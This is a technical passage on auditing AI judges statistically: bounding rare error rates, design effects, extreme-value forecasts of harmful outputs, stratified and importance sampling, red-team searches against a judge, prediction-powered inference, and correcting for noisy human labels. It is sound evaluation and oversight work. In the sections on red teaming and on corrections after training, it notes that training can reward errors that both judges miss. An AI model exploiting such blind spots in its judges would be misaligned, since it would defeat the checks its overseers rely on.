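When the auditor finds no errors at all, the upper limit has a simple form. The probability of no errors in n labels is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

When a sample of n labels contains no errors, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n, so 300 labels without an error still allow a rate of about 1%. This approximation is too crude for the ten tail responses in the random sample of 1,000, all of which the judge got right. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 instead gives an upper limit of 26%, thirteen times the invented judge's true rate.

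The rule gives a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the side that matters for safety. The two-sided exact interval puts only 2.5% on that side, so its upper limit is higher, at about 3.7/n, or 1.2% for 300 labels. An audit report should state which limit it uses.

A developer might turn the rule into a test and accept a judge only if 300 tail labels contain no errors. This test would often reject good judges. A judge with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. A judge would need a rate of about 0.07% to have an 80% chance of passing. Allowing up to three errors in 775 labels gives the same protection against a 1% rate, and a judge with a 0.5% rate would pass 46% of the time.

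The developer also can't keep drawing fresh samples until one contains no errors. A judge with a 1% error rate passes the 300-label test about 5% of the time, so it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

### Several responses to the same prompt

The calculations so far assume that each labelled response answers a different prompt. Labelling ten responses to each of 50 prompts often takes less work than labelling one response to each of 500, because the labeller has to understand each question and look up the facts only once. But a judge that is wrong about one answer to a question will often be wrong about others for the same reason, so a second label on the same prompt adds less information than the first.

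The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this. It is the correlation between the judge's errors on two responses to the same prompt. If errors are independent, ρ is 0. If the judge is always right about every response to a prompt or wrong about every one, ρ is 1. Suppose each prompt has m responses, and the variance of a single result is σ². The number of errors on one prompt then has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², where the second term comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of responses. Dividing by mσ², the variance for independent responses, gives the design effect:

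1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 500 labels carry as much information as about 135 independent ones (500/3.7).

The invented judge has the same error rate on every prompt, so its ρ is zero. A different judge could have the same 2% average but misjudge 31% of the tail responses to 6% of prompts and make no errors on the other prompts. Its ρ would be about 0.3. A sample of 50 prompts would include about three of the bad ones, and the estimate would depend heavily on whether the auditor drew one or six. Labelling more responses to the same 50 prompts soon stops helping, because with this ρ even an unlimited number would give no more precision than 50/0.3, or about 167, independent labels.

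In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) checked the formula against real evaluation results. In one benchmark, each template generates many variants of a school mathematics problem. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a small language model's measured accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only about half the time. The estimated ρ was 0.74 for variants of the same template but only about 0.03 for coding tasks from the same software repository.

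Multiplying the width of the intervals by the square root of the design effect mostly fixed their coverage. Qiu estimated ρ from a pilot study on other questions, and coverage on the mathematics problems rose to between 93% and 98%. The correction worked less well when the measure was whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Pilot estimates of ρ for this measure ranged from 0 to 0.61, and coverage with ten templates reached only 76%.

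These experiments measured how well models solve problems, not how well judges score responses, so they don't provide a value of ρ for an audit. Ten errors are too few to estimate ρ reliably. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for evaluation statistics, cites Miller's finding that accounting for repeated answers to the same question can more than triple the standard error. Tripling it corresponds to a design effect of nine, which would make 500 labels about as informative as 56 independent ones.

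If prompts are plentiful, an auditor can avoid the problem by labelling only one response per prompt. This suits best-of-n, which selects only one response per prompt anyway. The prompts also have to be independent of each other, unlike 500 questions about the same 20 documents.

### Audit scale and training scale

A failure that occurs in one response in 100,000 has a 99.5% chance of being absent from 500 labelled responses. In a training run that samples ten million responses, it will occur about 100 times, or more if the judge scores those responses highly. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 500 labelled responses rules out only rates above 0.6%, which is 600 times the rate of this failure. The auditor would need about 300,000 labels to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

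In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a small sample can miss. They gave five language models 313 harmful requests and used a judge to decide whether each response was harmful. For each request, they first generated one response by choosing the most probable word at each step, then drew 10,000 random responses.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one attempt | Requests with at least one in 10,000 attempts |
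|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one attempt but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000. Some of the increase with more attempts may come from the judge's mistakes. If the judge mislabelled one in 10,000 harmless responses as harmful, 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm in 10,000 attempts. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were rarer than that. If they were equally common for every model and request, they could account for at most 18% of requests, so most of the increase for Llama-3.1-8B would be real. But the judge could make more mistakes on some models' responses than on others'.

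### Extrapolating beyond the sample

Few developers can pay for 300,000 labels, so some researchers try to forecast rare failures from near misses. This requires a continuous score for how close each case came to failing, because 500 verdicts of "correct" don't show which cases nearly failed. The researchers use extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in 1,000 years from a century of records.

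Under fairly weak conditions, the part of a distribution above a high threshold u has a standard shape. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review, gives it as the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets its shape. A positive ξ means very extreme values remain fairly likely, and a negative ξ means the scores have a maximum. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), so the logarithm of the share of cases above a score falls linearly as the score rises. Only the cases above the threshold help fit the curve, and an auditor with 1,000 scores may have only ten or fifty of them.

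Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the straight-line version in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They wanted to predict how dangerous the worst of many thousands of queries would be, using a test of a few hundred. For each test query, they measured the probability p that the model would produce a particular harmful output, and converted it to the score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then took the ten highest scores and fitted a line,

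log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries with scores above ψ. The forecast for the worst of n queries is the score at which this line reaches a share of 1/n.

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log p by the same factor, where p is the worst query's chance of producing the harmful output. Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ for the worst query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, p will be about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

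Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For worst-query forecasts more generally, they reported that 72% were within a factor of ten, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. These are good results for such a long extrapolation, but the margin is still wide, since with an error of a factor of ten either way, a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%.

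The method also depends on the fitted line continuing beyond the data. For each topic, Jones and colleagues generated all the queries with the same model and the same instructions, so the most dangerous queries were probably similar to the rest. Real prompts are more varied. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on toxic prompts from real users. They forecast the highest probability, across prompts, that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although it covered only eight times as many prompts as they had used to fit the line.

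Schwarzer and Niekum traced such errors to several causes. Chance variation among the few highest scores makes the line uncertain and usually makes the forecast too high. If the true tail curves away from the line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. The worst case for an audit is a rare kind of prompt that the test set doesn't contain, because no line through the test scores can predict what happens on such prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 uses a notation that the judge can't read, 1,000 test prompts have a 90% chance of including none, while 100,000 prompts will include about ten.

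A change of shape can mislead an auditor who extrapolates. The invented judge's serious-error rate rises fivefold at the 99th percentile, from 0.2% to 1%. An auditor who expected another fivefold rise at the 99.9th percentile would forecast 5% for the top 0.1% of scores, but the actual rate is 11%.

An auditor can check an extrapolation by holding some data back, for example by fitting the line to 100 prompts and comparing its forecast with the result on 1,000. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025) describes a formal version, which predicts each of the highest observations from the ones before it and compares the prediction with the result. Sometimes the fit is plainly useless, as in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), where the researchers gave up estimating the upper limit of a score distribution because the estimate stuck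 to the highest observed score on every benchmark.

How much a successful check shows depends on which data were held back. Angell and colleagues used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they were forecasting for little more than twice as many queries. The queries were also 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, split at random, so nearly every request must have had versions in both parts. The result is therefore weak evidence that the predictions would be accurate for new kinds of request, or for a thousand times as many queries.

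Another obstacle with AI judges is that scoring near misses can take many labels. A natural score for a prompt is the probability that the policy writes a response that the judge wrongly accepts. Jones and colleagues could mostly calculate their probabilities directly from the language model, without sampling. When they had to sample, they drew at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked them with a keyword search. An auditor can do something similar if software can verify the judge's verdicts, as it can for some mathematics and programming tasks. If people have to check the verdicts, sampling on that scale would take at least a million labels, more than the 300,000 that the forecast was supposed to save. Importance sampling, which draws likely failures more often and corrects for having done so, can reduce the number of labels needed.

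## Oversampling likely errors and using a second judge

If people label 500 random responses from the hypothetical judge's top 1%, they will find that the judge got about 490 of them right. An auditor who has some idea where the errors are can label more responses there and fewer elsewhere, then correct for the uneven sampling.

### Stratified sampling

Suppose a second judge checks the first one's verdicts and flags those that look wrong. It flags 5% of the verdicts in the tail, and these include 80% of the serious errors. If the overall serious-error rate in the tail is 2.0%, the rate is 0.8 × 2.0% ÷ 5%, or 32%, among flagged verdicts and 0.2 × 2.0% ÷ 95%, or 0.42%, among the rest.

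In stratified sampling, the auditor takes a separate random sample from each group and weights its error rate by the group's share of the tail:

estimate = 0.05 × (error rate in the flagged sample) + 0.95 × (error rate in the unflagged sample).

On average this gives the true 2.0% however the auditor splits the labels, provided that both groups get some. The split does change the variance, which is

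0.05² × 0.32 × 0.68 / n₁ + 0.95² × 0.0042 × 0.9958 / n₂

for n₁ flagged and n₂ unflagged labels. The variance is smallest when each group's labels are proportional to its share of the tail times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's error rate. This rule, Neyman allocation, gives 137 flagged labels and 363 unflagged ones. The gain in the table is the variance for a simple random sample of 500 divided by the variance for the split.

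| Flagged labels | Unflagged labels | Standard deviation of the estimate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 475 | 0.55 points | 1.3 |
| 137 | 363 | 0.38 points | 2.7 |
| 250 | 250 | 0.42 points | 2.3 |
| 450 | 50 | 0.88 points | 0.5 |
| 490 | 10 | 1.95 points | 0.1 |

With the best split, 500 labels are about as informative as 1,360 random ones. But an auditor who puts nearly all the labels on suspicious responses does worse than one who ignores the second judge.

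Even with the best split, the result depends heavily on a few labels. The auditor can expect about 44 errors among the 137 flagged responses and only 1.5 among the 363 unflagged ones. Each extra flagged error raises the estimate by 0.04 points (5%/137), while each extra unflagged error raises it by 0.26 points (95%/363). With 44 flagged errors, the estimate is 1.6% if the auditor finds no unflagged errors, 1.9% with one, 2.1% with two and 2.4% with three. The auditor has a 22% chance of finding none. The estimate therefore depends largely on the errors that both judges miss, even though these make up only a fifth of serious errors.

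They also limit what the auditor can rule out. Suppose the sample contains 44 flagged errors and two unflagged ones. A cautious auditor could calculate an exact upper limit for each group, each with a 2.5% risk of error, and add the limits weighted by group size. The total is 3.9%, with at most a 5% risk that the true rate is higher. Ten errors in 500 random labels would give an upper limit of 3.4% at the same risk. Adding the limits is more cautious than necessary, but the comparison shows that a 2.7-fold reduction in variance need not lower the upper limit.

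The gain also depends on how many errors the second judge catches. If it still flags 5% of the tail but catches 95% of the errors, the best split has a gain of 6.5. If it catches only 40%, the gain is 1.3. Two judges built from the same model, or trained on the same preferences, will probably miss many of the same errors, so a weaker second judge that misses different errors from the first may be more useful than a stronger one that misses the same errors.

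The auditor also needs enough flagged responses to label. Getting 137 of them takes about 2,740 tail responses, so the invented judge has to score 274,000 responses instead of 50,000. Those tail responses give only a rough estimate of the flagged share, which lowers the gain from 2.7 to about 2.4.

In practice, nobody knows the two groups' error rates before labelling. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) recommends labelling a random pilot sample first and using its results to allocate the remaining labels, with a minimum sampling probability for every response. The minimum matters because a pilot with 100 unflagged responses has a 66% chance of containing no errors among them, and Neyman allocation would then give that group no further labels. In the paper's simulation, even ideal allocation reduced the variance by only about 7% compared with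 labelling at random, so a gain like 2.7 requires groups with very different error rates.

An auditor who watches the estimate as labels arrive may be tempted to stop once it looks good. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 responses each and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every response. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, a wider interval designed for continuous monitoring, contained it at every check in 99.5%.

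### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends the same idea to individual responses. Each response has its own probability π of being labelled, which might be higher when the second judge rates an error as more likely. Each error found then counts as 1/π errors.

Stratified sampling is a simple case of oversampling. In a pool of 10,000 tail responses, the best split of 500 labels assigns 137 to the 500 flagged responses and 363 to the 9,500 unflagged ones. Each error found in the flagged group therefore counts as 3.65 errors, and each one found in the unflagged group counts as 26.2. The labeled sample is expected to contain 43.8 flagged errors and 1.5 unflagged ones. With these weights, they represent about 200 errors in the pool, or 2.0%.

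The method requires π to be above zero for every response on which the judge could be wrong. If the auditor never samples some kind of error, weighting cannot correct for the omission. A very small sampling probability is not much better. With 490 flagged labels and ten unflagged ones, 96% of audits would find no unflagged error. They would give an estimate of about 1.6%, which is too low, with a misleadingly narrow ordinary 95% interval of plus or minus 0.2 points. The other 4% would give an estimate of 11% or more, which brings the average over many audits to the correct 2.0%.

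### Recent methods for sampling rare failures

Researchers have developed several ways to find rare failures of language models without drawing millions of random responses. They differ in how they guard against missing some kinds of failure.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, ICML 2026) used school mathematics problems made from nine templates, each with about 100,000 versions that differ in names, objects and numbers. The researchers took a majority vote over several answers from a model and counted a failure when the majority was wrong. Failures clustered around particular values. In one template, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved the number 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

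The sampler starts with all versions equally likely and, over ten rounds, raises the probability of values that appeared in failures. The final importance sample still draws between 10% and 50% of problems uniformly from all versions, a safeguard called defensive sampling. If the uniform share is 10%, no failure can count for more than ten times as much as it would in a random sample.

The largest gain was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the template above, with a majority vote over 16 answers. Random sampling needed 156 times as many problems to get an equally narrow interval. With a vote over four answers on the same template, it needed only 1.06 times as many, probably because a small vote leaves more scattered failures that the sampler cannot predict. This ratio was above two in most cases in the study, but there was no gain on a template where Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed 2.6% of the time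 and its failures were more spread out.

Most of the failure rates that Kim and colleagues could estimate were well above one in 100,000, the rate that corresponds to "five nines" (99.999%) reliability. When a million draws produced no failures, they could report only an upper limit of 0.00053%. Defensive sampling covers only the versions that the templates can generate, so the estimates leave out failures on other kinds of problem.

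Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, studied failures that arise by chance when a model responds repeatedly to the same prompt. They adjusted the model's weights until the failure became common, sampled from the altered model, and multiplied each result by the response's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, even counting the training of the altered model. These events involved the presence of particular tokens (words or word fragments), which made them easy to verify.

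The coverage problem is harder here because a response's weight is a product over all its tokens. If the altered model makes each token of a 100-token response 5% less likely, the response's weight is (1/0.95)¹⁰⁰, or about 170. Training can raise the probability of the failures that are easiest to find and leave others with very large weights. Yang and colleagues monitor the weights and hold the altered model closer to the original when they become unstable, but they cannot monitor the weights of failures that never appear in the sample. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, a small language model, the average 95th-percentile error for events with probability below 10⁻⁷ was 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16.

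Yang and colleagues also tested a method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) that repeatedly rewrites the end of a response and accepts or rejects each change according to a score. In their test, it found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues developed a rival method, but their result illustrates the danger that small edits may never reach a kind of failure that looks unlike the starting text.

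Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model rather than an altered one. They generate many responses in parallel, pause at intervals, and group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in failure. They then copy some responses in the groups that seem more likely to fail and drop some in the others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

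For example, suppose two of 100 unfinished responses look suspicious, and each response has a weight of 0.01. The method might continue with 50 copies from the suspicious group, each weighing 0.0004, and 50 from the rest, each weighing 0.0196. If five of the suspicious copies end in failure, they add 0.2 percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

Liu and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased for any grouping, because the original model writes every word. Poor grouping only makes the estimate less precise. But if none of the 100 responses starts in a direction that leads to failure, the method has no such response to copy. Copies also share their opening words, so 50 of them carry less information than 50 independent responses.

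All these methods estimate how often a generating model fails, and they need a way to recognise each failure. Kim and colleagues could calculate every correct answer from the template. Liu and colleagues count a response as a failure if a learned evaluator scores it above a threshold. If that evaluator were the invented judge, their method would be a good way to collect highly scored responses, but it wouldn't show which scores were wrong.

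If people had to provide that information, Kim and colleagues' search alone would take at least 5,000 labels, for ten rounds of at least 500 problems each. Measuring the invented judge's rate to within a quarter of its value takes only 3,000 random labels. Yang and colleagues used 128 responses for each estimate, which people could feasibly label, but their method covers one prompt at a time and needs a signal that guides training towards the judge's errors.

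### Errors found by adversarial search

Adversarial search, or red teaming, involves changing prompts or responses until the judge makes an error. One confirmed example proves that the judge can make a particular error, but it doesn't show how often the judge makes that error on the policy's responses. Yang and colleagues also draw this distinction.

Suppose a red team tries 10,000 edited responses and finds 40 that the hypothetical judge wrongly accepts. The 0.4% is the search's success rate, which depends on the red team's skill and persistence. The policy might write similar responses in 1% of the tail or almost never. Importance sampling could correct for this if the red team knew how likely its search was to try each response and how likely the policy was to write it, but a search guided by trial and error normally provides neither probability. For the same reason, a search that finds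 no errors doesn't give an upper limit on the error rate.

Mixing the red team's examples with a random sample makes the estimate worse. If 500 random labels contain 10 errors and an auditor adds 20 errors that the red team found, the apparent error rate rises from 2.0% to 5.8% (30/520).

But a discovered error can suggest a group to sample. Suppose the search shows that the judge overrates answers with invented citations. The auditor writes a rule to identify answers with suspicious citations, finds that 1% of the tail matches it, and has people label 50 random matches. If the judge made serious errors on 15 of them, this group contributes about 0.3 percentage points to the tail error rate. The remaining 99% of the tail still needs its own random sample, because the search doesn't measure how often the judge errs there.

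### Prediction-powered inference

A second judge can also improve an estimate from a simple random sample. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with the second judge's verdicts on a large unlabelled set and corrects them with a small labelled sample:

estimate = F + (E − F′),

where F is the share flagged in the large set, and E and F′ are the shares of errors and flags in the labelled sample.

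For the invented judge, F is 5%, far above the true error rate. A random sample of 500 labels will contain about ten errors and 25 flags, so the correction is −3 points and the estimate is 2.0%. The correction removes the second judge's bias on average, however inaccurate its verdicts are.

The correction adds noise, however. With this second judge, the variance is 1.9 times what it would be if the auditor ignored the flags and used the 500 gold labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare several versions, including PPI++, which avoids this problem by giving the flags less weight:

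estimate = E + λ(F − F′).

With a very large unlabelled set, the best λ is the covariance between errors and flags divided by the variance of the flags. Here it is 0.32, the difference between the error rates of flagged and unflagged responses.

Suppose the 500 labels happen to include 30 flagged responses instead of the expected 25, and people find 12 errors. The raw estimate is 2.4%, but flagged responses make up 6% of the sample instead of 5%, so PPI++ lowers the estimate by 0.32 points, to 2.1%.

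If ρ is the correlation between flags and errors, the greatest possible gain is

1 / (1 − ρ²).

For the invented judge, ρ² is 0.24 and the gain is 1.32, so the 500 labels with the flags are about as informative as 660 labels without them.

The formulas assume that a response's chance of getting a gold label doesn't depend on its flag or on what that label would be. If an auditor used the labels from the stratified sample without weights, the plain PPI formula would give an error rate of about −13%. Ameur and colleagues use a method that allows for unequal sampling. They predict the outcome for every response from information such as the judge's verdict. For each labelled response, they then add the difference between the gold label and the prediction, divided by π, the response's probability of being labelled. The result is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as the auditor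 knows π and no prediction uses the response's own label.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, an ICLR conference paper, proved a limit on these savings. They consider a model that assesses another model's work, with gold labels on a random subset. Let b be how often the assessed model is right, and A be how often the assessor's verdict on its work matches the gold label. If

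0.5 ≤ A ≤ b,

then ρ² is at most 0.5. The gain is therefore at most two, however many cheap verdicts the auditor collects. They also proved that no other unbiased method based on the same binary verdicts can have a lower variance than the best PPI estimate.

Here the invented judge is the assessed model and the second judge is the assessor. The invented judge is right on 98.0% of the tail. The second judge misses errors on 0.4% of the tail and raises false alarms on 3.4%, so A is 96.2%. The condition holds, and the gain of 1.32 is well below the limit.

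The limit arises because, when A is no higher than b, the second judge makes at least as many mistakes as the invented judge. The second judge's mistakes are its false alarms and the errors it misses, while the invented judge's errors are the ones the second judge catches and the ones it misses. The missed errors appear in both totals, so there must be at least as many false alarms as caught errors, and at most half the flags are right. If r is the share of flags that are right and p is the invented judge's error rate, the gain from PPI can't exceed (1 − p)/(1 − r), provided that flagged responses contain errors more often than average. With r at 32% and p at 2%, the gain is at most 0.98/0.68, or 1.44, even if the second judge catches every error.

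High agreement alone is therefore a poor reason to choose a second judge. A judge that flagged 1% of responses at random would match the gold labels 97.0% of the time, more often than the useful second judge does, but its gain would be 1. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that even very high agreement doesn't guarantee any saving.

A good enough second judge can exceed the limit. If it flagged only 2% of the tail and still caught 80% of the errors, its agreement would be 99.2% and the gain would be 2.7. This is most plausible when checking a verdict is easier than reaching it, for instance if the second judge can look up the correct dose of a medicine. The theorem also assumes that the auditor chooses responses to label uniformly at random. The stratified sample was not chosen this way, so it could reach 2.7 with the original second judge. Knowing the flags contributes a factor of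 1.3, and choosing which responses to label contributes a further factor of 2.1.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain for several judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot responses. With binary verdicts, the gain exceeded two only when a much stronger model assessed Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often well below two. Using a judge's probabilities instead of binary verdicts increased the gain, but it stayed below two when the assessed model was stronger than the judge. These experiments used whole benchmarks, where mistakes are much more common than serious errors in the invented judge's tail.

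### Corrections carried from one policy to another

A correction based on a judge's measured mistakes on one policy works for the next policy only if the judge makes the same mistakes equally often on both.

Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* with two judges and answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. He summarised each judge with Youden's J, which is the share of right answers it accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus one. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On the biology questions, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The last three columns show estimates of this difference, in percentage points.

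| Judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | No correction | Shared correction | Separate PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma 3's answers than the other model's. The shared correction adjusts both models' pass rates using a single set of judge error rates, and it made the comparison worse than no correction. With Mistral Large as the judge, the corrected 95% interval ran from −49.3 to −19.4, so the result was wrong but looked convincing. PPI++ with separate gold labels for each model got the direction right but overstated Gemma 3's lead.

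A shared correction can give a wrong comparison between two models even when their values of J are similar. On mathematics questions, the differences in J were small enough to be sampling error, and the two models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

Ameur and colleagues derived the size of this bias. Suppose a policy succeeds with probability θ, and the judge accepts a share s of its successes and rejects a share t of its failures. If the auditor corrects the pass rate with shares s₀ and t₀ measured on another policy, a large sample gives an estimate that is off by

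[θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1).

For example, if the judge accepted 90% of successes and rejected 80% of failures on the old policy, the denominator is 0.7. If the new policy succeeds half the time and the judge still accepts 90% of its successes but rejects only 60% of its failures, the corrected success rate is 64% instead of the true 50%. More labels from the old policy would not fix this error.

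This can happen even if the judge treats the policies the same way, because it may be worse at long responses and the new policy may write more of them. In an earlier analysis that Ameur and colleagues cite but did not rerun, three judges assessed AI agents that use websites. They accepted 84–88% of successful attempts in the shortest third but only 18–48% in the longest. In their own partly simulated test, Ameur and colleagues found that using the same correction for all four agents gave errors of up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 tries. When they instead labelled a random sample of each agent's attempts, the average error for each agent was below 0.3 points.

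The same problem affects the second judge's flags. Suppose training leaves the flagged share at 5% and the flagged error rate at 32%, but raises the unflagged error rate from 0.42% to 3%. An auditor who reuses the old rates will still report 2.0%, when the true rate is about 4.5%. This could easily happen if the developer also uses the second judge to penalise suspicious responses during training, because training can then still reward the errors that neither judge detects.

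New human labels on unflagged responses are therefore the most useful check after training. If people label 100 of these responses, they have a 7% chance of finding two or more serious errors at the old error rate and an 81% chance at the new one.

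## Errors in the gold labels

The calculations so far treat every gold label as correct. But people who check an AI judge misread doses, accept citations that don't exist and click the wrong button. The label error rate is how often a gold label differs from the verdict it is meant to record. Labellers also disagree because they want different things from a response, which is a separate problem. A medicine's safe dose doesn't depend on the labeller, so a label about it can be wrong.

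Suppose labellers flip 5% of their labels at random, regardless of whether the invented judge was right. A flipped label makes a right verdict look like an error, and an error look like a right verdict. In the top 1% of scores, where the true serious-error rate is 2.0%, the share of verdicts that look wrong is

0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.8%.

Of the 6.8% apparent error rate, 1.9 points come from real errors and 4.9 from label mistakes, so the judge was right in 72% of the apparent errors. A sample of 500 would contain about 34 apparent errors, giving an exact 95% interval of about 4.8% to 9.4%, well above the true rate. Labelling more responses would only narrow the interval around 6.8%.

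Labellers who are right 95% of the time can do this much damage because the tail contains 49 right verdicts for every wrong one, so they have far more chances to create a false error than to miss a real one. If they recognise a share r of the judge's errors and wrongly report an error on a share f of its right verdicts, then

apparent rate = r × p + f × (1 − p),

where p is the true rate. When p is small, f matters much more than r.

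*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles labeling errors when it estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. An AI model labels a daily sample. If 0.1% of views are violations and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false. If it also misses 10% of real violations, the measured rate is 0.19%, still 90% too high. Missed violations lower the measured rate by at most the share missed, but false positives can multiply it many times over. Pinterest therefore tunes its instructions to the model mainly to avoid false positives, and treats a sudden rise in violations as suspect until experts have checked the items that influenced it most.

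The same imbalance distorts tests of anything that detects rare cases. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 medical scans, 10% of them showing a disease, and a diagnostic system that was always right. If the labels wrongly mark 10% of the healthy scans as diseased, 900 healthy scans join the 1,000 diseased ones, and the perfect system appears to detect only 53% of cases. (The abstract links this figure to labels that are wrong on 5% of healthy scans, which would give 69%.)

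If 5% of the gold labels were flipped, a perfect second judge would appear to catch only 28% of the invented judge's serious errors in the tail. The second judge that really catches 80% of them and flags 5% of the tail would appear to catch 25%, so an auditor could hardly tell the two apart.

Label mistakes also remove nearly all the benefit of oversampling suspicious responses. With perfect labels, 137 flagged and 363 unflagged responses were as informative as 1,360 random ones. If 5% of the labels are flipped, the unflagged sample contains about 18 false errors and one or two real ones, each of which raises the estimate by 0.26 points. The variance is then slightly higher than for a simple random sample of 500. Even the best split for such labels, about 50 flagged and 450 unflagged, improves on random sampling by a factor of only 1.1.

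### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the auditor knows r and f, the formula for the apparent rate a can be solved for the true one:

p = (a − f) / (r − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. For the invented judge, it gives (6.8% − 5%)/(95% − 5%), or 2.0%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the pass rates that AI judges report, treating human labels as correct. If the human labels contain mistakes, the same formula can correct for them, using the human labelers' error rates instead of the AI judge's.

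The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate much less precise. With n labels, its variance is

a(1 − a) / [n(r − f)²],

which is 0.078/n here, compared with 0.0196/n for perfect labels, about four times as much. Most of the increase comes from the false errors, whose number varies by chance from sample to sample. So 500 of these labels are about as informative as 125 perfect ones, and measuring the rate to within a quarter of its value takes about 12,000 labels instead of 3,000. In about 6% of samples of 500, the corrected rate would be zero or negative.

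A small mistake about the flip rate is just as damaging. If the auditor assumes 4% flips instead of 5%, the corrected rate is 3.0%. At 6% it is 0.9%, and at 7% it is negative. A developer whose limit is 2.5% would reject the judge if the auditor assumed 4% and accept it if the auditor assumed 6%.

The auditor therefore needs a good estimate of the flip rate, which means giving the labellers cases with known answers. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, show that the variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

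[a(1 − a)/n + p²r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (r − f)²,

where m₁ is the number of known errors and m₀ is the number of verdicts known to be right. More audit labels reduce only the first term. With 500 known right verdicts, the corrected rate would still be uncertain by about 2.1 points either way, even if people labelled the entire tail.

The formula also shows how to divide the known cases between right and wrong verdicts. When p is 2% and labellers flip both kinds of label equally often, 49 of every 50 should be verdicts that the judge got right, because most of the uncertainty comes from false errors, which occur only on right verdicts. Dobi and colleagues likewise base the size of their checks on the number of items that don't break the rules.

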